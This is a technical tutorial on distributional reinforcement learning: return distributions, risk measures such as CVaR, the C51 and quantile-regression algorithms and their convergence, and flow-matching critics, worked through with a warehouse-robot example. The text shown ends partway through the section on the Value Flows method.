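# Predicting the distribution of consequences of a reinforcement learning agent's actions

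## From one expected value to a distribution of outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions produce good results. At each step, the agent observes the current state of its environment, which is whatever it acts on, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. People choose the rewards to express what they want. For example, a warehouse robot might gain points for delivering a parcel, lose a few for every second it takes, and lose many for falling over.

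One reward is a poor guide to whether an action was any good, since most consequences arrive later. The usual yardstick is the return, the sum of the rewards along one run:

$$Z = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a reward's weight with each further step. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 1 and 10 on three successive steps give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 10.

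Most reinforcement learning algorithms predict a single number for each action in each state, called the action's value. This is the expected return, or the average return over all the runs that could follow if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. An agent with accurate values can choose the action with the highest one. But an average doesn't show how the outcomes are spread around it. Some newer methods predict the full range of outcomes and their probabilities.

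### Why the same action can end differently

If a robot takes the same action from the same state twice, it may well collect different returns. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) lists three possible sources of this randomness, which are the transition to the next state, the reward, and the agent's own choice of actions. A wheel can slip on one crossing and grip on the next, and two customers can rate the same delivery differently. Many policies also pick some actions at random, often so that the agent keeps trying actions it has rarely tried. The resulting differences accumulate over the run.

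Hidden information has much the same effect. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on Atari video games, which run deterministically. In Pong, however, the exact timing of a reward depends on memory registers that the agent cannot observe, and its predicted return distribution had two separate peaks over five consecutive frames. In one Space Invaders situation, three of the available actions fired the laser too early and eventually lost the game. The agent's predictions for those actions put a substantial probability on a return of 0, well apart from the peak for surviving. An expected value would have fallen between the two, at a return that neither losing nor surviving produces.

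### Two actions with the same average

Suppose the warehouse robot can carry its parcel down a long corridor (action A) or over a steep ramp (action B). Action A always returns 10. Action B is quicker and returns 12 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 the robot falls and the return is −28. B's average return is 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × (−28) = 11.4 − 1.4 = 10, so an agent that knows only expected returns has no reason to prefer either action. Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2010) warned in *Nonparametric Return Distribution Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that maximises the expected return may incur rare, large losses that its users would want to avoid.

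Telling A and B apart requires another summary of the distribution, such as a quantile, the value below which a stated share of outcomes falls. Distributions with jumps, like B, need a more careful definition. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard one, in which the quantile at level τ is the smallest number z for which the probability of a return of z or less is at least τ. For B, the quantile is −28 at every level up to 5% and 12 at every level above that.

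So the 10% quantile of B is 12, higher than A's 10. Someone who judged risk by that quantile alone (the "value at risk" in finance) would conclude that the ramp is the safer route. But a quantile only marks where the bad tail begins. It doesn't measure how bad the outcomes in that tail are.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, fills that gap. It is the average of the worst stated share of outcomes, and the formula averages the quantiles q(τ) from 0 up to the chosen level α:

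$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(\tau)\,d\tau$$

At α = 10%, half of B's worst tenth of outcomes are falls and half are successful crossings, so the average is (0.05 × (−28) + 0.05 × 12) / 0.10 = −8. Action A scores 10 at every α.

| Summary of the return | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| 5% quantile | 10 | −28 |
| 10% quantile | 10 | 12 |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | −28 |
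| CVaR at 10% | 10 | −8 |
| CVaR at 50% | 10 | 8 |
| CVaR at 100% | 10 | 10 |

Some sources use a simpler formula for CVaR, the average of all returns at or below the quantile. *Return Capping* (2025), a paper on training agents to maximise CVaR, gives both versions and restricts the simple one to continuous distributions. The restriction matters for action B, whose returns are all at or below its 10% quantile of 12. The simple formula therefore averages all of them and gives 10, which hides the risk.

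CVaR favors A over B at every level below 100%, but the opposite preference makes sense in some settings. An agent that has the whole distribution can act on either preference. Ávila Pires and colleagues also define an "optimistic" CVaR, the average of the best share of outcomes. B's best tenth averages 12, so B wins by this measure. They have in mind searches such as the one for faster matrix multiplication algorithms, where one exceptional find is worth a lot and failures can be discarded. Animals seem to switch between the two preferences. In the lecture slides *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare cites a 1980 foraging experiment in which well-fed birds preferred a guaranteed meal to a gamble and hungry birds preferred the gamble.

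### Chance and ignorance

Two kinds of uncertainty can make the outcome of action B hard to predict. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in outcomes due to chance in the environment or the policy. Because of it, even someone who knew the exact odds of a fall could not say whether the robot's next crossing will end in one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of data or knowledge. For example, the robot may not know the odds because it has crossed the ramp only a few times.

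If p is the chance of a fall, the expected return of B is 12 − 40p, which is 11.6 when p is 0.01, 10 when p is 0.05 and 4 when p is 0.2. A learner that is unsure about p is therefore unsure about the expected return. More crossings reduce this uncertainty, but they don't reduce the spread of the returns themselves. If p is 0.05, the robot will know p very well after a million crossings, and about one crossing in twenty will still end at −28.

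A return distribution describes the aleatoric part. Bellemare and colleagues state that theirs captures randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. A robot that has crossed the ramp 20 times has a 36% chance of never having fallen (0.95 to the 20th power). If it has never fallen, its estimated return distribution for B would be a single spike at 12, which makes B look as safe as A and more rewarding. The distribution would not show that it is based on only 20 crossings.

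The term "value distribution" has two meanings. Bellemare and colleagues (2017) use it for the distribution of returns. In *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) use it for the learner's epistemic uncertainty about the expected return. To sample from their distribution, one picks an environment that is plausible given the data and computes the policy's expected return in it, which averages out chance. Luis and colleagues also note that the two distributions have different uses. A cautious policy for medical treatment has to account for chance, while an agent that wants to explore efficiently has to know what it doesn't yet know well. Some methods estimate both by training several return-distribution predictors. They use the spread within each predicted distribution to represent chance and the disagreement between predictors to represent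 the learner's uncertainty.

In practice the distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. The timing of a reward in Pong looks random to an agent that sees only the screen, but anyone who can read the game's registers can determine it. Learning also adds spread. Bellemare and colleagues list policy changes during training and approximation errors as further sources of apparent randomness in deterministic games. Many of their learned distributions looked like bell curves where they had expected one or two sharp values, and they suspected that this came from their method of dividing the returns into discrete steps. The width of a learned return distribution is therefore an imperfect measure of how much chance there is in the world.

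### Four meanings of "distribution of consequences"

So far the consequence of an action has been one number, the return. Researchers have also assigned probabilities to richer outcomes, and "the distribution of consequences" can refer to a distribution over any of at least four kinds. All four distributions depend on the policy the agent follows after the action, so a robot that slows down on ramps has a different distribution from one that does not.

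The distribution of total reward is the return distribution of the previous pages. It is enough to answer any question about how good or bad the total will be, such as the chance of a return below zero or the average of the worst tenth. But it doesn't show what caused the total. A return of −28 could come from a fall or from a crushed parcel. It is also specific to one reward function, so if the warehouse later doubles the penalty for falls, the old distribution is of little use.

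Predicting the distribution of future states removes the reward from the prediction. The standard object for this is the successor measure, the discounted share of time that a policy is expected to spend in each part of the state space. For a new reward function that depends on the state, multiplying each state's share by its reward and adding up the products gives the expected return, up to a constant factor. However, the successor measure does not capture the spread of returns, because the shares are averages over many runs. Suppose the robot spends on average 5% of its time on the floor at the foot of the ramp. It might pass through there on every run and stay for a twentieth of the time, or one run in twenty might end there for good. The successor measure is identical in both cases, so the warehouse manager cannot use it to tell them apart.

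Sometimes people care about a few specific quantities, such as energy used, damage done and minutes late. Any such signal that adds up along a run is a cumulant, and reward is one example. The joint distribution of several cumulants describes how they occur together. If 10% of runs are late and 10% cause damage, the share that do both could be anything from zero to 10%, and finding it requires the joint distribution rather than separate ones for lateness and damage. The joint distribution also yields the full return distribution for every new reward that is a weighted sum of the tracked cumulants, so the warehouse could double the penalty for damage without retraining anything. Ávila Pires and colleagues let rewards be vectors for reasons of this kind. In one of their applications the agent has to keep several internal quantities close to target levels, and in another it has to satisfy several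 constraints, each with its own coordinate. Someone has to choose the cumulants beforehand, so the distribution can't be used to predict noise if nobody tracked it.

Finally, one can try to learn the distribution over whole futures, where each outcome is an entire run. With it, one could answer all of the questions above, and also questions about order, such as whether the robot tends to slip before or after dropping its parcel. But this distribution is far larger than the others. A more manageable version, the distributional successor measure, describes how the division of time among the states varies from run to run, and leaves out the exact order of events. This is enough to distinguish the robot that lingers at the foot of the ramp in every run from the one that in occasional runs never leaves, and to compute the return distribution for any new reward that depends on the state.

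### From moments to full distributions

Richard Bellman, whose equation underlies most of reinforcement learning, wrote in 1957 that people fairly unanimously accepted "some average of the possible outcomes" as the measure of a policy. But *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion* (Jaquette, 1973) ranked policies first by their average return, then broke ties by the smaller average *squared* return, then by the larger average cube, and so on. This rule picks A over B because A's average squared return is 100 and B's is 176. Luis and colleagues trace the treatment of the return as a random variable to a 1982 paper by Matthew Sobel on its variance, but Jaquette's paper is nine years older.

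Variance does not distinguish unusually good returns from unusually bad ones. An action that returns 8 with probability 0.95 and 48 with probability 0.05 has the same average and variance as B. Several later methods tracked the average and variance and assumed that returns follow a bell curve, an assumption that Morimura and colleagues criticised in 2010. For B, a bell curve with the same average and variance puts the chance of a return of −28 or worse below 1 in 100,000, when the true chance is 1 in 20. Morimura and colleagues instead kept a collection of sample returns for each state, updated it as the agent gained experience, and calculated the CVaR from it. A companion paper, *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2012), fitted curves of a chosen shape, including lopsided ones with fat tails.

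These methods remained a specialist's tool for managing risk until 2017, when Bellemare, Dabney and Munos argued that the return distribution should be central to reinforcement learning generally. Their agent learned full distributions but chose actions using only their averages, and it still outscored DQN, the Atari agent whose design it borrowed, on 50 of 57 games. The field grew quickly after that, and by 2023 it had a textbook, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland. The 2010 and 2017 methods use the same recursion, which relates the return distribution at one step to the return distributions at the next.

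## How a return distribution is learned from single steps

The standard methods for learning a return distribution use temporal-difference learning, which needs only single observed steps: a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The most direct alternative is to run the policy to the end many times from the same state and action and record the returns, which is slow when there are many states and long runs. Temporal-difference learning instead uses the model's prediction for the next state in place of the return from the rest of the run. Training one prediction on another is called bootstrapping, and it works because returns have a recursive structure.

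### The distributional Bellman equation

In the sum that makes up the return, everything after the first reward is γ times the return that starts one step later. Rewards and next states can vary by chance, so Bellemare and colleagues write this as an equation between distributions:

$$Z(x,a) \overset{D}{=} R(x,a) + \gamma Z(X',A')$$

Here x is the current state, a is the action, R is the reward, and X′ and A′ are the next state and action. The D above the equals sign means the two sides have the same distribution, so any given range of values has the same probability on both sides. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation for expected returns.

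To compute the right-hand side, we take the return distribution of each possible next state and action, multiply every value in it by γ, add the reward, and mix the resulting distributions, weighting each by the probability of that state and action. Suppose the warehouse robot loses 1 point for the time it takes to reach the ramp, and finds the ramp dry with probability 0.9 and wet with probability 0.1. The return is always 12 from a dry ramp, and 12 or −28 with equal chance from a wet one. With γ = 0.9, a 12 becomes −1 + 10.8 = 9.8 and a −28 becomes −1 − 25.2 = −26.2. The robot's return before it sees the ramp is therefore 9.8 with probability 0.95 and −26.2 with probability 0.05.

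Because the recipe mixes the distributions instead of averaging their values, the fall remains visible in the distribution one step earlier. If the reward and the next state are related, as when a robot loses points exactly when it ends up on the floor, the mixture has to cover pairs of reward and next state.

The same method can improve a wrong guess. In an example from Munos's (2019) lecture slides, every reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance and γ is ½. If the first guess is that the return is always 0, one update gives 0 or 1, each with probability ½. A second gives 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, each with probability ¼, and ten updates give 1,024 equally likely values. The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 2 because the rewards act as the binary digits of the return, and each update makes the guess accurate to one more digit.

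### Why the updates converge for a fixed policy

To say that the guesses approach the truth, one needs a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. For returns, which lie on a line, the cheapest plan matches equal quantiles, so the distance is the average gap between them:

$$W_1(U,V) = \int_0^1 |q_U(\tau) - q_V(\tau)|\,d\tau$$

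The distance between the robot's corridor (always 10) and ramp (12, or −28 in one run in twenty) is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 38 = 3.8. It belongs to a family of distances W_p, one for each number p of at least 1. W_p raises each gap to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. W_∞ is the largest gap, which is 38 for these two routes.

In Munos's example, the W₁ distance from the first guess to the truth is 1. It falls to ½ after one update and ¼ after two. This follows from what each part of the recipe does to two competing guesses:

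- Adding the same reward to both shifts them together and leaves their distance unchanged.
- Multiplying both by γ multiplies every gap by γ.
- Mixing over next states and actions cannot produce a distance larger than the largest one that went into the mixture.

So if the two guesses differ by at most d at every state and action, they differ by at most γd after an update. Bellemare and colleagues proved this for every p ≥ 1. An update with this property is called a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it from any initial guess. The true return distribution satisfies the Bellman equation, so it is that fixed point. To reduce the error to less than a tenth of its initial value, 22 updates are enough when γ = 0.9, and 230 are enough when γ = 0.99.

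The proof depends on the choice of distance. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "Always 0" and "always 1" have a total variation distance of 1. Halving both returns gives "always 0" and "always 0.5", which still share no outcomes, so the distance is still 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how badly one distribution predicts samples from another, also fails to shrink when returns are halved. This matters because popular training losses, including the one in C51 below, use the KL divergence.

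### Why the guarantee fails when the policy improves at the same time

So far the policy has stayed fixed. An agent looking for a good policy usually updates its predictions as if it will next take the action with the highest predicted average return. When a different action becomes the highest, the update switches to that action's return distribution, which can be completely different.

Bellemare and colleagues give a small example. State 1 always leads to state 2, with no reward and no discounting. In state 2, a safe action ends the run with a return of 0, and a risky action ends it with +1 or −1, plus a small bonus ε. The risky action is better because its average return is ε. Suppose the estimated returns are correct except that the bonus is −ε instead of ε. For ε = 0.01, the estimate is off by only 0.02. But the risky action's estimated average is now −0.01, so the next update picks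 the safe action and copies its return of 0 back to state 1. The true return there is 1.01 or −0.99, an average distance of 1 from 0, so one update has made the largest error 50 times bigger.

The average return at state 1 is off by only 0.01 after that update. In general, the averages still converge at the usual rate even when the distributions jump around. If ε is exactly 0, both actions are optimal, and the predicted distribution may never settle. For example, if the tie is broken by picking the risky action whenever the current prediction at state 1 is 0 and the safe one otherwise, the prediction alternates forever between the two actions' return distributions.

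Ties between optimal policies are the main obstacle to convergence. *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* summarises the positive result that, if there is only one optimal policy, the repeated updates converge to its return distribution. With finitely many states and actions, this happens because the best action in each state stops changing once the predicted average returns are accurate enough. From then on, the agent is in effect evaluating a fixed policy. If there are several optimal policies, the predictions may describe an agent that switches between them from step to step.

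*One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead keeps only the randomness of the next step and replaces everything after that with its expected return. This update is a contraction even when the policy is improving, because it passes back only averages. However, the prediction leaves out later risks. If the robot is certain to reach the place from which its average return is 8, and loses 1 point getting there, the one-step method predicts 6.2 with certainty (−1 + 0.9 × 8), even though the robot might fall two steps later.

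### Fitting a distribution into a computer

In Munos's example, the number of possible returns doubles with each update and is infinite in the limit, so nobody can run the exact update for long. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, break practical algorithms into four approximations. First, the algorithm stores each distribution as a limited set of numbers. It then uses one observed step instead of averaging over all possible steps. It projects the resulting target, which means converting it back into the form the algorithm can store. Finally, it moves its prediction only part of the way towards the target.

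The partial move is needed because one step is a noisy sample. If the robot finds the ramp dry, the target contains no falls, but if the ramp is wet, falls make up half of it. Small moves let these targets average out to the correct mixture.

The two standard representations of the return distribution are those used by C51, which learns the probability of each return in a fixed list, and QR-DQN, which learns the returns themselves and keeps their probabilities fixed.

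### Fixed bins: C51

C51 is the 2017 Atari agent of Bellemare and colleagues, named after its 51 bins. These are single values, spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10. For each action, a neural network outputs 51 probabilities that add up to 1. After the agent observes a step, the update goes as follows:

1. Compute each action's average return in the next state and pick the action with the highest one.
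2. Take that action's distribution, multiply each bin value by γ and add the observed reward.
3. Move any result below the lowest bin or above the highest bin to the end of the range.
4. Split the probability of each result between the two nearest bins, giving more to the closer one.
5. Adjust the network so that its prediction for the original state and action moves towards this target.

Step 4 is the projection, and a version with three bins shows what it does. Let the bins be 0, 5 and 10, the reward 1 and γ 0.9, and let the next return be 0 or 10 with equal chance. The target values are 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, each with probability 0.5. The 10 already has a bin. The 1 lies a fifth of the way from 0 to 5, so four fifths of its probability goes to 0 and one fifth to 5:

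| | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | – | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 5.5 | 20.25 |
| After projection | 0.4 | – | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 22.25 |

The mean is unchanged by design. Sending the 1 to its nearest bin would be simpler, but it would lower the mean to 5, and such errors can change which action looks best. Rowland and colleagues showed that a version of the algorithm with C51's projection finds the optimal policy if only one policy is optimal and all targets stay inside the range. The range matters because step 3 does not preserve the mean. With a reward of 3, the targets would be 3 and 12, and cutting the 12 to 10 would lower the mean from 7.5 to 6.5.

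The variance rises because the projection splits a single value between two bins. A value that lies a distance u above one bin and v below the next gains a variance of u × v. Here the gain is 1 × 4 = 4 for half of the probability, so the total variance rises by 2. The next update starts from the widened distribution and may widen it again. With C51's spacing, one projection adds a variance of at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But if γ is 0.99, most of that variance carries over to the next update, and the accumulated variance can approach 0.04 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 2. So a return that may involve no chance can be given a standard deviation of about 1.4. This probably explains the bell curves that C51 predicted for deterministic games.

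The projection also invalidates the convergence proof, since the combined update is no longer a contraction in W_p for p above 1. Rowland and colleagues proved convergence using the Cramér distance instead. This distance is the square root of the integral, over all z, of the squared difference between the two distributions' probabilities of a return of at most z. Each projected update multiplies the error in this distance by at most √γ, so repeated updates again converge to a single limit. If all true returns fit in the range, the squared distance between this limit and the truth is at most the bin spacing divided by 1 − γ.

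So finer bins bring the limit as close as we like to the true return distribution, but the bound is weak at the settings people use. With C51's bin spacing of 0.4 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the squared Cramér distance is 0.4 / 0.01 = 40, but any two distributions on C51's range of length 20 are already within 20 of each other by this measure. The bound is therefore uninformative for C51, and C51's accuracy has to be measured.

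Step 5 uses the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for training classifiers. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from target to prediction. The convergence theory uses the Wasserstein distance, but minimising that distance generally doesn't work with sampled targets, as Dabney and colleagues explain. Suppose the robot learns the probability of a fall from one crossing at a time. The true probability is 5%, the robot predicts q, and the distance between a fall and a success is 1. The Wasserstein distance between the prediction and the outcome is 1 − q after a fall and q after a success. The average loss is therefore 0.05(1 − q) + 0.95q = 0.05 + 0.9q, which is smallest at q = 0, so the robot would learn that it never falls. The average cross-entropy loss is smallest at the correct value of 5%.

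Rowland and colleagues proved that learning from sampled steps converges for an algorithm slightly different from C51, one that replaces a small share of the old distribution with the target. They left open whether learning with C51's loss also converges. *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) cites a paper on that question, *Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2025).

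### Adjustable quantiles: QR-DQN

Dabney and colleagues reversed the representation in QR-DQN (quantile regression DQN), which fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. For each action, the network outputs N returns, each with probability 1/N. These returns can take any value, so there is no need to choose a range in advance or split probability between bins.

Each output estimates a particular quantile. With N = 5, the levels are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the midpoints of five equal slices of probability. Dabney and colleagues proved that placing the N values at these quantiles minimizes the W₁ distance to the target distribution.

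To learn a quantile from samples, they use quantile regression, a method better known from economics. Let θ be the current estimate of the quantile at level τ, and α the learning rate. When a target arrives, the rule is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\text{target} < \theta\})$$

where the last term is 1 if the target is below θ and 0 otherwise. For the 10% quantile, each target below θ pushes the estimate down by 0.9α, and each other target pushes it up by 0.1α. Here is the combined effect of 100 targets, if θ barely moves in the meantime:

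| Targets below θ | Total push up | Total push down | Net movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 × 0.1α = 9.5α | 5 × 0.9α = 4.5α | up by 5α |
| 10 | 90 × 0.1α = 9α | 10 × 0.9α = 9α | none |
| 20 | 80 × 0.1α = 8α | 20 × 0.9α = 18α | down by 10α |

The pushes cancel only when a tenth of the targets fall below θ, which makes θ the 10% quantile. If the distribution has jumps, there may be no such θ. On the ramp, 5% of returns are below any θ between −28 and 12, so the estimate keeps rising until it reaches 12. Above 12, all returns are below the estimate and push it back down. It settles at 12, the ramp's 10% quantile.

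In reinforcement learning the targets come from bootstrapping. The agent takes all N predicted returns for the next state, multiplies them by γ, adds the reward, and applies the rule to every pair of a current estimate and a target:

$$\theta_i(x) \leftarrow \theta_i(x) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\tau_i - \mathbf{1}\{r + \gamma\theta_j(x') < \theta_i(x)\}\right)$$

The three-bin example can be reworked with N = 2 estimates, at the 25% and 75% levels. If the next state's estimates are 0 and 10, the targets are again 1 and 10. Suppose the current estimates are 4 and 6. Half of the targets are below 4, so the lower estimate changes by α(0.25 − 0.5), a decrease. Half are also below 6, so the upper estimate changes by α(0.75 − 0.5), an increase. The estimates keep moving until they reach 1 and 10. Their variance is then 20.25, the same as the target's, whereas the bins had raised it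 to 22.25.

Quantiles can miss rare outcomes that fall between the levels. With five quantiles, all the estimates for the ramp end up at 12, because even the lowest level, 10%, is above the 5% chance of a fall. The estimated average rises from 10 to 12, so the ramp now looks better than the corridor. With twenty quantiles, the lowest level is 2.5%, so one estimate goes to −28 and the other nineteen go to 12, which gives the correct average of 10. QR-DQN used 200 quantiles on Atari, so its lowest level was 0.25%.

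The rule also ignores how far a target is from the estimate. A return of −2,800 pushes the estimate down no more than a return of −28. This stops a few extreme rewards from destabilising training, but the estimates reflect the size of a disaster only if one of the quantile levels falls within the disaster's share of the probability.

Dabney and colleagues suspected that pushes of constant size might hinder a neural network when its estimates are nearly right. They also tried the quantile Huber loss, in which the push shrinks in proportion to the error once the error is below 1. This version scored better, but its outputs are not exactly quantiles. Suppose the return is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The 25% quantile is 0, but the Huber version's estimate θ settles where the average upward push, proportional to 0.25(1 − θ), equals the average downward push, proportional to 0.75θ, which happens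 at θ = 0.25. The discrepancy matters most when returns differ by around 1 or less.

### The quantile level as an input

QR-DQN's quantile levels stay the same throughout training. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) makes the level an input to the network. The network takes a state and a number τ between 0 and 1, and estimates the τ-quantile of the return for each action. One part turns the state into a list of numbers, and another turns τ into a list of the same length. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and its last layers convert the product into the estimates, one per action.

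At each training step, the agent draws several random quantile levels for the current state and several more for the next state. It compares every current estimate with every target and applies the quantile Huber loss as before. The number of draws can change from one update to the next. Accuracy depends on the size of the network and the amount of training, whereas QR-DQN's accuracy was strictly limited by its number of outputs.

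A trained implicit quantile network can also generate sample returns. Each τ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 produces one sample, and the average of many samples estimates the expected return. If τ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1 instead, the average estimates CVaR at 10%, with no retraining. However, the design does not force the output to rise with τ, so an undertrained network may put its 10% quantile above its 20% quantile.

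### What quantile learning converges to

For years there was no proof that QR-DQN's learning rule converges when it learns from sampled steps. The usual proofs treat each update as a noisy version of a contraction, and quantile updates don't fit that description because they depend only on whether a target is above or below the estimate. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2024) proved convergence for a fixed policy and a separate set of quantiles for each state. The proof requires the learning rate to shrink faster than 1/log k, where k is the number of updates, while its sum still grows without limit. Because no single reward can cause a large quantile update, the rewards need only a finite average, whereas proofs for ordinary temporal-difference learning typically also require a finite variance. The proof does not cover neural networks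 or policies that change during training.

The estimates converge to a fixed point of an operation that applies the exact Bellman update and then keeps only the chosen quantiles. This operation is a contraction in W_∞, so there is usually one limit, but there can be more when a quantile is not unique. For example, if the targets are 1 and 10 with equal probability, half of them lie below any number between 1 and 10, so the estimate of the 50% quantile does not move in either direction on average. In a two-state example, Rowland and colleagues saw the estimates reach a region of such points and then keep moving within it.

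Even a unique limit may differ from the true quantiles. The operation discards information at every step, and bootstrapping carries the resulting error into the next prediction. Rowland and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9, where a good state gives a reward of 2 per step and a bad state gives −1. With two quantiles per state, the predicted distribution for the good state puts half its probability on a return of 20. The true probability of that return is zero, because it requires staying in the good state forever.

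To see how this happens, suppose that each state has a 60% chance of lasting another step and a 40% chance of switching to the other. The limit can then be worked out by hand. It is about 5.8 and 20 for the good state, and −10 and 4.2 for the bad one. These are the targets that the good state receives:

| Source of the target | Target | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad state, lower estimate (−10) | −7.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
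| Bad state, upper estimate (4.2) | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Good state, lower estimate (5.8) | 7.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Good state, upper estimate (20) | 20.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The 75% quantile of these targets is 20, because the first three make up only 70% of the probability. The target of 20 is computed from the upper estimate itself, since 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. The upper estimate therefore stays at 20, the return if the good state never ended, even though the chance of staying there for just 20 more steps is about 4 in 100,000. The predicted average for the good state is 12.9, while the true expected return is 6.8. In the bad state, the same circular calculation keeps the lower estimate at −10, the worst possible return.

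More quantiles shrink the damage without removing it. As long as the chance of staying is above one half, the top estimate in the good state remains at 20 for any number of quantiles, but with 100 of them it carries only 1% of the probability. Rowland and colleagues found a very close fit to the true distribution at that number. They also proved a general bound. If returns lie between V_min and V_max, the W₁ distance between the limit with m quantiles and the truth is at most

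$$\frac{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}{2m(1-\gamma)}$$

In the two-state example, the returns lie between −10 and 20, so the bound is 150/m. With two quantiles that is 75, which is useless because the returns span only 30. With a hundred quantiles it is 1.5. But the bound applies only to the average error over all quantiles. The largest error, W_∞, generally does not shrink as m grows, so the most extreme estimates can stay wrong. The lowest few quantiles therefore need caution when the goal is to avoid rare disasters, because they matter most for that purpose.

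The bound is also a worst case. If all chance events happen in the first k steps of a run, Rowland and colleagues multiply it by 1 − γᵏ. With returns in the same range and only the first step uncertain, it drops from 150/m to 15/m. They therefore recommend quantiles over fixed bins in mostly deterministic environments, since bins spread the probability even at steps that involve no chance.

More quantiles also take more data to learn. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that with a well-tuned learning rate, the W_∞ distance between the estimates and their limit after T updates is proportional to √(m/T), up to logarithmic factors. Their result assumes that every update covers all states. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same dependence for a method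 that estimates a model of the environment from n samples and then computes the quantiles from it. Doubling the number of quantiles halves the bound on the error in the limit but multiplies the sampling error by about 1.4. Balancing these errors requires the number of quantiles m to grow with the cube root of T, so making good use of twice as many quantiles takes about eight times as many updates.

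## Flow-based models of the return, and the effect on average performance

C51 and QR-DQN describe a return distribution with a fixed set of numbers. In 2025 and 2026, several groups instead trained generative models, the kind of network that produces images from random noise, to produce sample returns. Most used flow matching, which learns to move random numbers until they follow the data's distribution. Researchers call a network that predicts returns a critic, and call the flow-matching versions flow critics.

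### Turning noise into returns

Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the basic recipe. Applied to returns, it goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number ε, the noise, usually from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Also draw a return y from the data.
2. Pick a random time t between 0 and 1, and compute the point z = (1 − t)ε + ty, which lies on the straight line from the noise to the return.
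3. Train the network to predict the velocity y − ε from z, t, the state and the action. A point moving at this velocity gets from ε to y in one unit of time.

Many such lines pass through or near the same point, so the network learns their average velocity. To generate a return, one starts from a new noise sample and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 in small steps.

The steps have to be small. For example, the warehouse robot's ramp returns 12 with probability 0.95 and −28 with probability 0.05. At t = 0 the point is pure noise, unrelated to the return at the other end of its line, so the best prediction of its velocity is the average return minus the noise, 10 − ε. A single step from t = 0 to t = 1 would therefore move every point to 10, a return that the ramp never produces. With small steps, the points can separate, because a point that is already low probably lies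 on a line to −28 and its predicted velocity turns downwards. About 5% of the points end near −28 and the rest near 12.

An agent that learns from single steps has no complete returns to train on, so flow critics bootstrap. After a step with reward r, a slowly changing copy of the critic, called the target network, generates a sample return z′ for the next state and action, and r + γz′ replaces y. Using this copy keeps the targets from shifting with every update. Over many steps, the targets have the distribution given by the right-hand side of the distributional Bellman equation.

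### How Value Flows trains its critic

*Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains the whole path from noise to return to satisfy the Bellman equation, not just its endpoint. At every flow time t, the loss penalizes differences between the velocity at a point z for the current state and the target network's velocity for the next state at (z − r)/γ, the point that becomes z after multiplying by the discount γ and adding the reward r.

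On its own, this loss gave very poor results on some tasks, and Dong and colleagues warn that it can produce a velocity of zero everywhere, in which case the model just returns its noise. This likely happens because the Bellman equation has only one solution, so a distribution that satisfies it at every t must be the same at every t, and a velocity of zero is enough to achieve that. Dong and colleagues therefore added the ordinary flow-matching loss with targets r + γz′. On one puzzle task, choosing the right weight for this second loss multiplied the success rate by 2.6.

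The trained network gives the expected return cheaply. The initial velocity for the ramp is 10 − ε, which averages 10 over the noise, so nobody has to generate any returns. For the variance, Value Flows measures how strongly the generated return φ(ε) responds to a small change in the noise:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{d\varphi}{d\varepsilon}\right)^2\right]$$

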